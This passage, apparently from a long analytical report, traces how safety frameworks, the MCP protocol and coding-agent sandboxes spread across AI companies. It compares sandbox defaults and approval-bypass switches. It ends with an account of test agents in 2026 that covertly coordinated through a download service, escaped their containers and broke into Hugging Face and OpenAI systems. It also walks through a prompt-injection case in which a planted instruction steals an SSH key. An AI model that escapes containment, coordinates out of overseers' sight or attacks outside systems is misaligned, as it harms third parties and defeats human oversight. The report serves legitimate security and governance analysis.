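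Other policies differ more, although "framework" had become a common name for them by April 2025. Cohere's covers malware and discriminatory outcomes, while most of the others concentrate on catastrophes. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Google DeepMind tracks the risk that a model will manipulate people on a large scale, whereas OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in April 2025 because it no longer fitted the company's definition of severe harm.

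None of METR's nine elements is about containing an agent while a lab trains or tests it. Protecting the weights from intruders does not stop the model from reaching other people's computers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives restricted permissions as an example of a possible defence against a model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, but does not require them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse only for models released outside the company. The frameworks spread to twelve companies but contained little about agents being trained or tested internally.

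### Imitation or a shared deadline

There is some direct evidence of copying. A footnote in Google DeepMind's framework lists Anthropic's policy updates and OpenAI's framework among the work that informed it. But it also lists British government guidance, METR's index and publications of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so similar wording could have come from any of these sources or from specialists who advised several labs.

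Judging by the dates, OpenAI seems to have been responding more to governments than to Anthropic. It had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and Britain asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit that November. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises what OpenAI published on 26 October for the summit. OpenAI reported progress on its July commitments and described the Preparedness Framework it was developing. Anthropic's policy was then five weeks old, so OpenAI could have borrowed the idea, but it could also have been working on a similar document already.

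Outside pressure is easier to see among the later companies. Google DeepMind published just before the Seoul summit, and six companies published in the month of the Paris deadline. They look more like Weber's example of people opening umbrellas when it rains, each responding to the same event, than like companies imitating one another. The threshold model also fits poorly with what happened next. Twelve adopters should have exerted more pressure than three, yet no company joined them between March and December 2025. The eight remaining companies may have had unusually high thresholds, since several are small or sell mainly outside the United States.

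The most plausible account is that governments largely determined the timing of companies' publications, and Anthropic and METR influenced their content. Legal pressure has since grown, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that May to explain how it meets new Californian and European rules.

### A protocol that rivals adopted unchanged

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spread without a summit or a government deadline. Before it existed, developers generally had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a tool. With MCP, the maker of a tool writes one server, a small program that lists what the tool can do and accepts requests in a fixed format. Each AI application contains a client, which fetches the list and shows it to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the request, and the server carries it out and returns the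 result. Connecting five applications to twenty tools would take 100 separate connectors without MCP, but only five clients and twenty servers with it.

Anthropic released the specification on 25 November 2024, along with free code for building clients and servers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support on 26 March 2025, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, did so on 9 April. In December 2025, Anthropic transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which oversees many shared software projects.

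OpenAI followed Anthropic's protocol, MCP, no faster than it had followed Anthropic's framework, which took three months. Google took about four and a half months to follow the protocol and eight to follow the framework. The larger difference is that both companies wrote their own frameworks, with their own thresholds, but supported Anthropic's protocol itself. This is much stronger evidence of copying, because they named the design and used it. They also had little room to adopt MCP in name only, because a product that gets the format wrong cannot connect to the servers, and developers notice at once.

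Compatibility explains why OpenAI would adopt a competitor's design. By March 2025, developers had written many MCP servers, and OpenAI could make all of them available to its customers by adding a client. If it had created a new format, there would have been no servers for it at first. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT plugins, a tool system tied to its own product, in March 2023 and closed them about a year later.

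OpenAI had reason to adopt Anthropic's format because it was ahead in tools, which were the network that mattered here. Katz and Shapiro's model might seem to predict that OpenAI would refuse, but only if the network is measured by users, since OpenAI had far more of them and large firms tend to resist compatibility. Anthropic benefited too, because developers had more reason to write a server once ChatGPT could also use it. The format's move to a foundation then reduced the risk that Anthropic would later change it to suit itself.

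Each new MCP server makes the protocol more valuable to everyone who uses it, but a safety promise doesn't attract other labs in this way. If Anthropic has promised to pause at some threshold, OpenAI doesn't gain customers or tools by promising the same. OpenAI would lose less by pausing together with Anthropic than by pausing alone, but a capable third lab that promised nothing could keep working and win customers from both.

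MCP spread quickly without strong security. Until a revision in March 2025, its specification had no standard way for a server on the internet to check who was calling it. The specification also advises applications to get the user's consent before running a tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this. A server that runs outside an agent's sandbox opens the same gap as Docker. A shared format for sandbox rules could spread as MCP did and still let each lab set loose rules.

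### Clauses that depend on rivals

Because one lab's restraint achieves less when another lab doesn't match it, several labs took their rivals' behaviour into account in their frameworks. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. If it did so, it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

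OpenAI added a fuller clause on 15 April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area. It must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), repeated these conditions more briefly.

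Google DeepMind's framework of 17 April 2026 reaches a similar result through its risk assessment. It states that if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It also allows the company to accept a level of security for model weights as adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

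Such clauses have a reasonable justification. If anyone can download a dangerous model, withholding a similar one protects few people, and a cautious lab that falls behind loses influence over how others behave. But every lab can reason this way at the same time. In a hypothetical example, four labs have safeguards of strength 8, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model with safeguards of strength 2. A rule to stay more protective than the newcomer would let all four drop to 3. Each could argue that its own drop adds little to the risk the newcomer has already created, although the four drops together might add a lot. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

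If a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at comparable or lower cost, the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", though not necessarily to delay a model to do so. This is close to a written commitment to fast following, but it depends on Anthropic having strong evidence of what the competitor did, which would be hard to get for an internal sandbox. A separate clause commits Anthropic to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

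### Promises loosened or missed

Anthropic had been revising its promises well before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed staff to put frequency ahead of quality. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment, which it called needlessly complex, to define the tests for each capability level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question didn't depend much on theft by the few employees capable of it. These technical reasons are plausible, but most of the changes also made the policy easier to meet.

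The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's announcement added that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The announcement also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve the security that Anthropic's highest levels would require. The revised policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

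*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the widely read AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken promise, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth much. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic did break a promise, but the promise was about future protections, and it kept its current ones. It weakened the promise because it feared competition in which a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

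OpenAI's framework of December 2023 allowed it to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version instead required models of High capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Fortune (2025) described the change as allowing "high risk" releases, and even "critical risk" ones if a rival had released one first. The comparison is a little unfair, because the old levels measured risk after safeguards and the new ones measure capability before them. Still, the new rule leaves more to OpenAI's judgement than the old fixed ceiling did.

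Some labs missed deadlines. Some Seoul signatories never published a framework, and xAI, which said in February 2025 that it would finish its draft within three months, took until August. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached that level for cyberattacks, and linked to the 2025 framework as the one in force. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that the company needed an approach that went beyond that framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework, a step the company described as streamlining.

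The old framework still had some effect. It requires safeguards during the development of Critical models, and OpenAI invoked it on 7 August, when it could not yet rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing environments and sandboxed execution among the measures the company was introducing, and says that it paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. But OpenAI took these steps only weeks after its models escaped a test environment, so it is hard to know how much the framework would have achieved without that escape.

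## Coding agents are sold with sandboxes, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic moved first with both its safety framework and MCP, but not with sandboxes. When it announced one for Claude Code in October 2025 and urged others to adopt the technology, OpenAI, Google and GitHub already offered some form of isolation with their coding agents, and Cursor, an AI code editor from the start-up Anysphere, was testing a sandbox with its users.

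### Who shipped first

OpenAI released Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a developer's terminal, on 16 April 2025. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *openai/codex* (2025) that the tool was open source and that its instructions told the model it was working in a sandbox. In its most automatic mode, Codex ran every command with the network off and could write only to the project folder and temporary files.

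GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced a coding agent for its Copilot service at a Microsoft conference in May. It runs on GitHub's computers instead of the developer's, in what ITPro's *GitHub just unveiled a new AI coding agent for Copilot* describes as a temporary environment. By 15 July, the agent's internet access was limited by default, according to GitHub (2025). Google released Gemini CLI, another open-source terminal agent, in June. Users could sandbox it with Seatbelt or containers but had to turn either one on themselves, according to an early version of its guide, *Sandboxing in the Gemini CLI*.

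| Date | Product | What the company shipped |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI Codex CLI | Sandbox for automatic commands |
| May 2025 | GitHub Copilot coding agent | Temporary hosted environment |
| June 2025 | Google Gemini CLI | Optional sandbox |
| Late September 2025 | Cursor 1.7 | Sandbox in beta |
| October 2025 | Anthropic Claude Code | Optional sandbox, and a hosted version |
| 29 October 2025 | Cursor 2.0 | Sandbox on by default on Macs |
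| 2 June 2026 | GitHub Copilot on the developer's machine | Optional sandbox in preview |

Anthropic was the last of the five companies to offer a sandbox if betas and hosted services are counted. GitHub was last if only sandboxes on the developer's own machine are counted. Its local sandbox left preview on 7 October 2026, almost eighteen months after Codex's release.

All five companies offered some form of sandbox within about six months of Codex, whereas Firefox took more than eight years to follow Chrome. This fits the prediction, based on Rogers's theory, that sandboxes would spread quickly in products. But speed alone doesn't show that the companies copied each other.

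### Copying, or the same few tools

Codex, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Cursor all use Seatbelt on Macs, where they had few alternatives. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* describes the four options Cursor considered. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers could run only Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. That left Seatbelt, which Apple had deprecated in 2016 but which, the engineers note, Chrome still uses. Any company that wanted an agent to run ordinary Mac programs without a long wait would probably have chosen Seatbelt, even without copying a competitor.

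Cursor also had its own reason to build a sandbox. Its *Agent Sandboxing* explains that users were listing commands the agent could run without asking, and that even harmless-looking ones such as "find" gave the agent more power than anyone intended. Cursor decided to restrict what all commands could reach instead of writing more detailed rules for each one.

The companies' designs differed on Linux, which offers more choice. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex used Landlock to protect files and seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks chosen system calls, to cut off the network. Anthropic chose bubblewrap, and Google used containers, with gVisor as a stricter option. Cursor combined Landlock and seccomp itself because no existing open-source project could handle its ".cursorignore" files, which list files the agent must not see.

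OpenAI's switch to bubblewrap in version 0.115 of Codex is the most likely case of one lab later copying another, since it brought Codex closer to Claude Code. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* records the switch but gives no reason for it. But bubblewrap was a well-known Linux tool long before Anthropic used it, and OpenAI's engineers could have switched because it can hide files and cut off the network in one step.

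The network rules also became more alike. Claude Code launched with a proxy that checks each site, while Codex and Cursor turned off network access. Cursor added site-by-site controls in version 2.5, in early 2026, and by June OpenAI offered an optional proxy with its own list of permitted sites. That order is consistent with both companies following Anthropic. However, GitHub had let customers edit a list of permitted sites in July 2025, before Anthropic's announcement, and users of agents without network access were bound to ask for exceptions.

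Outsiders saw Anthropic as the follower in hosted agents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* quotes Dan Shipper, the head of a media and software company, who wrote that the web version of Claude Code lets users start tasks from a browser or phone "like Codex".

The companies most likely developed their first sandboxes separately, because they all had customers who were tired of permission prompts, and they could all use the same operating-system tools. Copying is more plausible for the changes of 2026, when each company could study the others' documentation and, for some products, their code. None of the companies has said that it took its sandbox from a rival, so even the copying in 2026 is inferred from dates and design.

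### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer permission prompts comes from its own internal use. Anthropic did not publish the number of employees or sessions, the time period, or the kinds of task the figure covers.

It also did not measure attacks. Anthropic's announcement does not compare how often the agent leaked a file or damaged the machine, with and without the sandbox, when working on projects with planted malicious instructions. Nor does it report the number of accidents before and after the sandbox was introduced. Either comparison could have shown a security benefit.

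The figure depends heavily on which of Claude Code's two sandbox modes is in use. According to Anthropic's current documentation, most commands that run inside the sandbox need no approval in "auto-allow" mode, while the usual prompts still appear in "regular permissions" mode. Both modes place the same restrictions on files and the network, so an equally strong sandbox could remove most prompts or none, depending on the mode.

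Loosening the sandbox would reduce the number of prompts further, and removing all its restrictions could eliminate them. If Anthropic let commands contact any site on the internet, for example, the agent would stop less often to ask about new sites, but an attacker could steal data more easily.

Fewer prompts might still help security if people read the remaining ones more carefully. Those prompts are also more likely to matter, because many concern an action outside the sandbox. But most of Anthropic's paid testers accepted a dangerous command even early in a session, so reducing the number of prompts would probably not make most users reliable reviewers.

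In February 2026, Betts and colleagues at Cursor reported that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, which is about twice as large, because the companies counted different events and started from different products. Claude Code originally asked before most commands, while many Cursor users had already approved long lists of them. Cursor's comparison may also reflect differences between the people who used the sandbox and those who didn't.

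A buyer can't learn much from either number about how much protection the sandboxes give. Anthropic claimed in its announcement that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", but it warns in its documentation of November 2026 that isolation reduces the impact of a breach without eliminating the risk.

### What free code saves a follower

Anthropic released the code for its sandbox as a separate package, the sandbox runtime. A developer can put the package's command in front of another command to run it in the same kind of sandbox that Claude Code uses. This also works for other companies' agents and for MCP servers. Anthropic recommended the technology to "other AI companies" in one version of its announcement, dated 8 October 2025, and to "others" in the version on its engineering blog.

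Codex and Gemini CLI were already open source, so competitors could read and reuse their sandboxes too, but each sandbox was part of a larger program. A small company could add Anthropic's package without working out which parts of a rival's agent to reuse.

With the package, a later adopter doesn't have to write its own Seatbelt rules, bubblewrap commands or proxy, or discover by accident which files need extra protection. For example, the package stops commands from changing a project's Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a developer saves a version of the code. Leaving these hooks unprotected would leave a way out of the sandbox.

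Free code doesn't cover the work of making an agent useful inside the sandbox. When Betts and colleagues first tested Cursor's agent with restrictions, it often tried the same blocked command repeatedly. They had to rewrite the descriptions of its tools, show it which restriction had caused each failure and sometimes suggest that it ask for more access. Cursor then spent three months extending the sandbox to three operating systems. In the five-lab example, free code might remove only a small part of the cost of 10, because each company still has to adapt its own agent and answer complaints when something stops working.

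A company that adopts Anthropic's runtime also inherits its weaknesses. When a session starts on Linux, the runtime lists the files it will protect, so it doesn't protect the Git hooks of a repository that the agent downloads later. On a Mac, it checks files when the agent tries to write to them, which avoids this gap. In November 2026, Anthropic still labelled the runtime a research preview whose settings might change, which could deter companies that need a stable product.

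Smaller companies seem to have borrowed at least the vocabulary of Anthropic's sandbox. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the documentation for a data company's coding agent, uses the same setting names as Anthropic for readable, writable and forbidden files, and for blocked sites. Bike4Mind's *CLI Sandbox* describes a mode called "auto-allow", a name Claude Code also uses. Neither company mentions Anthropic's code in these documents, so they may have copied the names and written the rest themselves.

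Larger rivals built their own sandboxes. GitHub's local sandbox relies on Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC), which converts one set of rules into the native controls of Windows, macOS and Linux, according to GitHub (2026). Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot each have their own settings, so a company that uses all four has to write its rules four times. Katz and Shapiro's model would lead us to expect this from firms that see little benefit in making it easy to switch.

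Microsoft controls Windows, which gives it an advantage that Anthropic's free package cannot provide. Betts and colleagues found that existing Windows isolation tools suited browsers better than general programming, and said they were working with Microsoft on what was missing. On Windows, Cursor and Claude Code run their sandboxes only inside WSL2, Microsoft's built-in Linux environment. If Microsoft makes the native tools easy for others to use, it could reduce the work of adding a sandbox for every company that follows.

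### Defaults in the latest versions

Companies now offer so many sandbox settings that the defaults matter more than the list of features. The table describes Codex as of June 2026, Cursor as of May (from its *Terminal* documentation), Gemini CLI as of August (from Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*), and Claude Code and GitHub's products as of the autumn.

| Agent | At first start | Files | Network | If the sandbox cannot start | Administrator's control |
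| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Codex CLI | On | Writes to project and temporary folders | Off | Shows a warning | Central file of requirements |
| Claude Code | Off | Writes to project and temporary folders; reads almost everything | New sites need approval | Runs commands unsandboxed | Can require the sandbox and refuse to start without it |
| Cursor | On | Writes to project and temporary folders; reads almost everything | Blocked, or a list of common sites once enabled | Asks before running commands | Controls the sandbox, network and off switch |
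| Gemini CLI (Mac profile) | Off | Writes to the project; reads broadly | Open | Not stated in the guide | Not covered in the guide |
| Copilot on the developer's machine | Off | Lists set for each project | Set for each project | Command fails with an error | Can require rules that developers cannot weaken |
| Copilot on GitHub's machines | On | Temporary environment | List of recommended sites | Not stated in the documentation | Can force the firewall on or off |

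These sandboxes differ greatly in how much they protect, which isn't clear from their names. In the earlier example, a planted instruction tells the agent to send a developer's SSH key to a stranger. Codex blocks network access by default, so the theft fails. In Claude Code with the sandbox on, the command can read the key but needs approval to contact a new site. In Gemini CLI with the sandbox on, the default Mac profile lets a command read the key and send it anywhere. Google offers five stricter profiles and recommends using the most restrictive one that allows the work to continue, but the default mostly protects against unwanted changes to files.

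Cursor's built-in list of sites shows how hard it is to choose a middle ground. It has nearly a hundred entries, including github.com, google.com and all addresses ending in googleapis.com. Developers need many of these sites to install software, but an attacker can open an account on some of them and receive stolen data there. Administrators can supply their own list. According to a reply in *Cursor 2.5*, a thread on Cursor's forum, that list replaces the defaults entirely, so administrators can allow far fewer sites.

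Products also differ in what they sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers commands the agent runs in a shell, the text interface to the operating system. Its built-in file tools and any MCP servers run outside the sandbox, under separate permission rules or with the user's full access. GitHub's firewall for the hosted agent has a similar gap, and GitHub warns in its documentation that a sophisticated attack may bypass the firewall. The local version of Copilot can also apply its sandbox to some MCP servers.

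Hosted agents protect the developer's computer whatever its settings. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex goes further by splitting each job into two phases. It first installs software, using the network and any passwords the customer has supplied. It then removes the passwords and, by default, cuts off the network before the agent starts. A malicious instruction in the project can't then make the agent steal those passwords, though it can still make the agent damage the code it is editing.

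GitHub's local agent has the safest documented behaviour when a sandbox cannot start. If the operating system cannot enforce the requested rules, the command fails (GitHub, 2026). Cursor goes back to asking for approval, which protects an unattended machine because nobody is there to approve the command. Claude Code continues without the sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a startup warning when Linux lacks the necessary support but doesn't specify whether commands then run.

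Administrators can close many of these gaps. A company can require Claude Code's sandbox on every machine and prevent developers from loosening it. Claude Code then won't start on ordinary Windows, where the sandbox doesn't work. This makes the setting useful for enforcing security but awkward for a company whose programmers use Windows.

### Switches that turn protection off

Developers say an agent is in "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once") when it approves all its own actions. Docker's *YOLO Mode* lists such a switch for each of the main coding agents. The switches have similar names but do different things, which can be dangerous.

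In Codex, the "--yolo" flag, whose full name is "--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox", removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox. Codex's web search normally reads saved copies of pages from an index that OpenAI maintains, but with this flag it reads live pages. This exposes the agent to more text that an attacker could have planted, while it runs without a sandbox.

Claude Code's "--dangerously-skip-permissions" flag removes most permission prompts but doesn't turn off a sandbox that is already on. Claude Code also has an escape hatch that lets the agent rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Normally a user or an automated checker has to approve the rerun, but with the flag set, the command runs without approval. Users who combine the flag with the sandbox therefore can't rely on the sandbox to contain every command unless they also disable the escape hatch.

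Cursor's equivalent is a setting called "Run Everything". Other exceptions are less obvious. Commands on a Cursor user's approved list run outside the sandbox, and when a sandboxed command fails, the user can permanently add it to that list. In Claude Code, a rule allowing a program such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, also approves running it outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Each exception solves a real problem, such as a testing tool that won't start, but exceptions tend to accumulate.

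There is little data on how often people turn protection off. The nearest figure comes from Betts and colleagues, who reported in February 2026 that a third of requests on supported platforms ran with Cursor's sandbox. Cursor had made the sandbox the default on Macs almost four months earlier. The engineers didn't say why the other two-thirds ran without it. Some users may have chosen "Run Everything" or kept approving each command, and some may have been on the business plans that Cursor left out of the first release.

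The figure, which counts requests rather than people, is close to the 38% of respondents in Prasakis's informal survey who used a sandbox. Both suggest that most use of coding agents was still unsandboxed after the main products had started offering sandboxes. Turning sandboxing on by default helps, but old settings and exceptions can still leave many users without it.

A product's design can also encourage people to turn off approval prompts. Cursor's command-line tool suggests turning on automatic running once a user has enabled it three times in a row. Running commands automatically is sensible if they stay in the sandbox but risky otherwise.

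### Sandboxes from outside suppliers

Because built-in sandboxes vary so much, other companies now sell or give away isolation tools that work with several agents. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer Ashley Kingscote (2026) lists more than a dozen products and calls the market "exhaustive and exhausting". Kingscote thinks ready-made systems may be enough for coding agents on a developer's own machine.

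Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a microVM with its own private copy of Docker, so the agent can't escape through the machine's normal Docker service. It supports Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Cursor, Copilot and other agents, and starts them with permission prompts skipped. Docker, which has an obvious interest in presenting this arrangement as safe, argues that "the sandbox is the safety, not the prompt". The design is a reasonable way to protect the machine, but it makes the choice of which files, passwords and sites the agent can use inside the sandbox more important.

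Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released Strands Box in October 2026 to address another limit of ordinary sandboxes. They can allow an agent to read a customer file and to contact a certain website, but they can't stop it from contacting the website after reading the file. Zorz (2026) explains in *Strands Box* that the tool runs the agent in a Seatbelt sandbox and sends its commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. Each checkpoint applies the same rules and uses the same record of what the agent has already done.

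A company can write a rule that blocks web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data. The rule applies even if a Python script read the file and a separate shell command tries to send it. Other rules can let the agent publish code only after the tests pass, or limit the agent's spending to $100 a day.

If a developer gives an agent direct access to a folder, Strands Box doesn't record when the agent reads those files, so a rule about customer data would never take effect for them. AWS's Marc Brooker, one of the engineers behind Firecracker, also acknowledges that the system depends on more code than a simpler sandbox, and that mistakes in that code could let an agent get around the rules. In October the tool was free but still a preview, and it ran only on recent Macs.

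Sandbox products from outside the AI labs could help sandboxing spread, because buyers can use the same product with agents from different labs. A company can run Claude Code and Codex in the same type of microVM, for example, and manage them the same way. These products may also reduce the pressure on labs to improve their own defaults, since a lab can send cautious customers elsewhere. Anthropic already recommends a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime for unattended work, because the sandbox built into Claude Code covers only shell commands. People who never think about isolation are unlikely to install any of these.

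### Agents that still run without isolation

Many agents run without a sandbox even though the product includes one. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the Copilot app don't sandbox the agent's commands by default. On Windows, Claude Code's built-in sandbox works only inside WSL2.

Personal agents are harder to secure with a sandbox because people use them to read their mail, manage their calendars and act through their accounts. A sandbox can protect the rest of the computer and still leave the agent able to send a damaging email. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through messaging apps. At that time its sandbox was optional, and without it the agent's tools ran directly on the machine. NVIDIA now offers a separate sandbox, OpenShell, that supports OpenClaw and blocks network connections unless the user has allowed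 them.

Open code also affects adoption among Chinese developers. Alibaba's Qwen Code began in 2025 as a modified copy of Gemini CLI, so it started with Google's sandbox, which was off by default. The sandbox is part of the program that carries out the commands rather than the language model, so a company can run a Chinese model in a well-isolated agent or an American model with no isolation.

Some smaller products have gone further than the leading labs. Zed, a code editor, turns its agent sandbox on by default and blocks network access and writing outside the project. It also doesn't let the agent ask for permission to change Git's internal folder, because a malicious hook placed there would run outside the sandbox. Bike4Mind, another smaller product, offers a sandbox but leaves both it and the network filter off by default.

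### How far products have moved toward a standard

On the five-step scale, the product setting has reached the first step and part of the second. The third is uneven.

| Agent | Step 1: offered | Step 2: on by default | Step 3: cannot be off without the operator knowing |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Codex CLI | Yes | Yes | Partly: a warning if support is missing |
| Claude Code | Yes | No | Only with stricter settings |
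| Cursor | Yes | Yes | Mostly: returns to asking for approval |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Copilot on the developer's machine | Yes | No | Yes, once the user has turned it on |
| Copilot on GitHub's machines | Yes | Yes | Partly: a repository's administrator can disable the firewall |

Among the agents that run on a developer's machine, Cursor comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It doesn't fully meet the third, because commands on a user's approved list run outside the sandbox without a new prompt. GitHub's local agent handles failures more strictly, but its sandbox is off by default.

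Claude Code is the most surprising entry, because its sandbox remained off by default a year after Anthropic urged others to use the technology. This is possibly because Anthropic found another way to remove permission prompts. It made auto mode the default in 2026, so an automated checker now reviews most actions. In its documentation, Anthropic describes the checker as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary" and recommends adding a sandbox. But users already get much of the convenience without one. That weakens the commercial argument that helped sandboxes spread so quickly, and it could leave Anthropic with less reason to accept the complaints that a stricter default would bring.

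## Sandboxes fail inside AI labs, spring and summer 2026

Companies that sell coding agents publish their sandbox settings, but labs publish very little about the sandboxes in which they train and test their own models. Outsiders learned how well those sandboxes worked mainly from accidents. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each acknowledged that agents in a test had acted against real computers or people. An American firm reported that a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had escaped its sandbox.

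Most of these cases came from tests of hacking ability. Labs run these tests before releasing a model to find out how dangerous it could be, and they often switch off the filters that stop customers from using it for attacks. The sandbox then has to contain a model instructed to break into computer systems.

### From a missing file to the attack on Hugging Face

Many of OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents in them still had to install software. OpenAI connected these sandboxes to an internal download service, which kept copies of public software packages and could fetch more from the internet. OpenAI intended most agents to work alone but gave many of them the same login for this service. It described what followed in a technical report dated 26 August.

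The first signs came during training. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not download. It tried to get online through the download service and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file used the service to leave a note asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this around then.

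In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the service while taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' heavy traffic brought the service down late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, found that agents had controlled it, and fixed the security flaws it knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

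A day later, agents had a new message board and had regained internet access through another flaw in the same service. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working logins, already exposed online, for Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Over the next three days, agents used the logins and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on dozens of its servers and copy four private code repositories.

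Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose it was. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research network. By the end of that day, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the breach began.

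The sandbox failed to isolate agents from both the host and the internet. The tests ran in containers, and on 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their container. A stronger sandbox would not have been enough, because other agents had already reached the internet on 8 July through the download service.

### What OpenAI concluded about its own practice

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got past it by combining several unknown flaws in the download service. OpenAI considered the flaws only part of the explanation. It also found that it had left out safeguards its customers' agents have, and that early warnings had not reached the right people.

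Customers' agents run with standing instructions to stay within bounds, a second model can review risky actions, and filters block dangerous hacking requests. None of these protections applied in the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. That reason doesn't apply to monitors that only read, because they don't lower a model's score. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) of most of its internal coding agents, but it had not run one on these tests. This fits the prediction from Rogers's theory that protections would spread more slowly inside labs than in products.

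OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made the estimate by running the monitors on old records, but it had already improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one. A page also helps only if someone acts on it. The 27 June alert reached responders two weeks before the breach, and they correctly identified what the agents were doing, but the test continued.

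The failure to escalate probably mattered at least as much as the missing monitors. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board, although colleagues had seen it in use in May. They dealt with a broken service and restarted the tests with the same kind of agent and task, connected to the same service.

The tests made things worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to find the board and join in.

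### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to its offices to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

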